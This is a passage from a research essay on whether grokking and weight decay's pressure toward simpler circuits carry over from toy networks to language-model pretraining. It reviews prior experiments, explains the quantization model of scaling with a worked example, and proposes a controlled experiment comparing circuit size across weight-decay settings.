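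The experiment also gives some support to condition 5. Wang and colleagues replaced internal activations to see which affected the answer. They found that layers up to the fifth look up the first fact and store the person who links it to the second, and later layers look up the second fact. This circuit is easy to follow but not as compact as it could be, because it stores many facts twice.

The second copy includes only facts that the network needed for the second step during training. The network never learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, even after two million training steps. It did generalise to such facts when the task was to compare two entities, because it could look up both in the same layers. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers also helped it combine such facts. The architecture therefore determined how general the preferred solution could be.

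Here the networks had to store arbitrary facts, were larger than in most toy experiments, and used a weight decay of λ = 0.1, as language models do. The stronger the decay, the sooner the networks generalised, as the toy account predicts. But the facts were artificial, and the networks trained on each one more than a thousand times.

### Wikipedia facts with toy-like training

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) replaced the invented facts with facts from Wikipedia. They took these from a set of questions that each require several facts. The set had only about one inferred fact for every two atomic ones. A similar eight-layer network fitted these data perfectly but did not improve on new questions late in training.

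They then used a language model to generate more facts and questions. For questions that compare two places, this gave 1,000 atomic and 8,000 inferred facts, a ratio of 8. The extra data raised accuracy from 59% to 96% on comparisons involving facts that had never appeared in a training inference. On questions that chain facts together, a ratio of 6.25 raised accuracy only from 3% to 7%. Training on full paragraphs also brought only modest gains.

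The comparison result shows less than it may seem to. A typical question asked whether two places are in the same country, so a guess would often be correct. Abramov and colleagues also left analysing the network's circuits to future work, so it is unclear whether the network replaced memorised answers with a rule.

This study moved away from invented names and, in one version, from short standard sentences. It kept the small dataset and thousands of repetitions, and set λ to 1, ten times the usual value for language models. The researchers had to make the data more like a toy dataset to get the delayed improvement. The experiment therefore shows that grokking can occur with real facts, but gives no reason to expect it at the original ratio.

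### The missing range of repetition

Comparing repetition and total decay shows where the series of experiments stops. The figures for Wang and colleagues and for Abramov and colleagues assume that the learning rate stayed at its peak.

| Experiment | Uses of each training example | Total decay (η × λ × steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, when the network generalised | about 10,000 | about 10 |
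| Wang and colleagues, when accuracy was nearly perfect | about 1,100 | about 7 |
| Abramov and colleagues, comparison task, longest run | about 17,000 | about 15 |
| Kim and colleagues, 300 million parameters | 16 | about 60 |
| Large open models | about 1 | roughly 5 to 160 |

Total decay is similar across much of the table, but repetition varies by a factor of thousands. The bridging experiments changed the data's content and the network's size but kept the repetition that lets a network memorise answers. Kim and colleagues used few repetitions, but they trained on ordinary text and measured only losses and benchmark scores. To connect the two groups, researchers would need to track a skill with an exact rule, embedded in ordinary text, as the number of repetitions falls from about a thousand to one.

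### Thousands of skills and one smooth curve

The lack of visible grokking in pretraining has another possible explanation. A large model might grok thousands of skills at different times, so that the total loss looks smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, provide a mathematical model that could support this idea. They assume that a network's abilities consist of separate units, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. It learns the most useful quanta first, and the share of predictions that depend on quantum number k is proportional to

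k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number. If learning a quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a, then after n quanta the average loss is about

a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1)),

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of 1/k^(α+1) over all k. This is a smooth power law, although every single ability arrives in a jump.

To see how this works, take α = 1, so that the shares are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These numbers add up to 1.645. Suppose each skill lowers its own loss from 1 to 0, and skill k takes k² steps because rarer skills take longer to learn. After the third skill, at step 9, the remaining loss is

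(1/16 + 1/25 + 1/36 + …) / 1.645 = 0.173.

The same sum gives the loss at later steps:

| Step | Skills learned | Total loss | Drop caused by the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.173 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.019 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

From step 10 onwards, training ten times as long cuts the loss to about a third. By step 10,000, a new skill lowers the remaining loss by only about 1%, too little to notice on a noisy curve.

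Michaud and colleagues trained a small network on 500 tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 1s and 0s included an odd number of 1s. Some tasks were much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

But a sudden drop is not necessarily grokking. One set of these networks trained on fresh examples throughout, so they had no memorised answers to replace. Training took a while to find each rule. Induction heads also form abruptly without a memorising phase. Even if language models learn in thousands of jumps, it doesn't follow that weight decay causes the jumps or that the models become simpler.

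### What could refute the claim

A smooth loss curve can't test the claim, because skills that all improve gradually would produce the same curve.

Michaud and colleagues looked for jumps in Pythia models of different sizes by measuring the loss on individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at a particular model size, but on most it improved across several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends on many quanta, or discrete units of learning, at once. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because one can always divide a gradual improvement into smaller jumps. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

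They also suggest training several models of each size from different random starting points, to check whether the sharp drops are just noise. Researchers would have to look at each model separately, because jumps at different times average into a smooth curve across models just as they do across skills. If a skill is all or nothing, nearly every model should have either a high or a low loss on it.

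How loss falls with training time is a weaker test. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how steeply loss falls. In Pythia, however, Michaud and colleagues measured exponents of 0.037 to 0.06, below the roughly 0.077 their formula implies. Such mismatches could come from the assumption about how long rare skills take to learn, so they don't settle whether learning happens in jumps.

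The claim about grokking is easier to refute than the claim about jumps because it makes more predictions. For each skill, the model should first do well on repeated examples and only later on new ones. Memorised answers should lose influence in between, and stronger weight decay should make the improvement on new examples come earlier. Researchers could test this on a hundred skills with known rules, chosen before looking at any training curves, since a search through thousands of skills would turn up some sudden improvements by chance. If accuracy on repeated and new examples rose together for nearly all of the chosen skills, or if weight decay did not affect the timing, the claim would fail for those skills.

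The lags reported for OLMoE and for grammar do not meet this standard, because neither study varied weight decay or showed that memorised answers lost influence.

### A decisive experiment

A better test would train matched language models with different amounts of weight decay and compare their circuits. The models could have 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Most of the text would be ordinary web text, used once. Researchers would add several kinds of arithmetic written in invented words, so that no examples occur elsewhere in the corpus. Each training example would appear once for one kind of arithmetic, about 30 times for another and about 1,000 times for a third. Researchers would also hold back some examples for testing. For a fixed amount of text, more repetition leaves fewer distinct examples, so they would need pilot runs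 to check that the model can still learn each rule.

At each size, the researchers would train five versions of the model:

- two with total decay of 10 and 40, the amounts at which the modular-addition network generalised and finished training;
- two without decay, whose learning rates follow the effective learning rates of those runs, as in the test by D'Angelo and colleagues;
- one without decay and with an unadjusted learning rate.

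With three random starting points for each, this makes 45 runs. All of them should use 32-bit numbers, because rounding errors can cause runs without weight decay to fail.

The experiment needs the unadjusted run because matching the effective learning rate may remove the effect under study. In a fully scale-invariant network, a perfectly matched run would learn the same function. If the matched runs had equally small circuits and the unadjusted run had larger ones, simplicity pressure would exist, but developers could produce it with a learning-rate schedule alone. Any difference between the matched runs would have to come from weights whose scale matters, such as those in the embedding and output layers.

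Researchers should compare saved models with the same loss on ordinary text and the same accuracy on the added arithmetic. Otherwise, a model might have a smaller circuit only because it has learned less. They could measure circuit size using Gao and colleagues' method and compress the weights using DeMoss and colleagues' method.

Decomposability requires a separate test. Researchers could identify the parts of a circuit using half of the test examples, then predict how removing each part would affect performance on the other half and on unrelated tasks. If the predictions were accurate and the removals did little damage to unrelated tasks, that would mean the parts are separable. The researchers making the predictions should not know how much weight decay was used to train each model, and they should first show that their tools can recover a known algorithm hidden in a dense network.

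The two sides predict different results when they compare runs with decay to their matched runs without it:

| Measurement | If the toy pressure operates in pretraining | If it depends on toy conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit size, examples used once | Smaller with more decay | No difference |
| Circuit size, examples used 1,000 times | Smaller with more decay | Possibly smaller with more decay |
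| Delay before new examples are solved, where examples repeat | Shorter with more decay | Shorter only at high repetition |
| Separability of parts | Better with more decay | No better at low repetition |
| Effect in larger models | About as strong | Weaker or absent |

The rows could show different results. If weight decay made circuits smaller but no easier to separate, models would become more compact without becoming easier to interpret. Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. A 5% reduction, for example, could be real but of little use to anyone trying to understand a model.

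The trend across the three sizes would indicate how far the result extends. If weight decay reduced circuit size by about 30% at every size, we could reasonably expect a similar effect in somewhat larger models. If the reductions were 40%, 20% and 10%, and kept halving with each tripling of model size, the reduction would be less than 1% at 81 billion parameters. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate such a trend to much larger models, and the largest models also differ in using Muon and mixtures of experts.

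Developers could check the result on one of these models without training it twice, by continuing from a late pretraining checkpoint with and without weight decay at the same effective learning rate. If the whole run had a total decay of 40, the last quarter would contain at most 10, and less if the learning rate was falling. This might be too little for a full cleanup, but it should be enough to show whether circuits begin to diverge.
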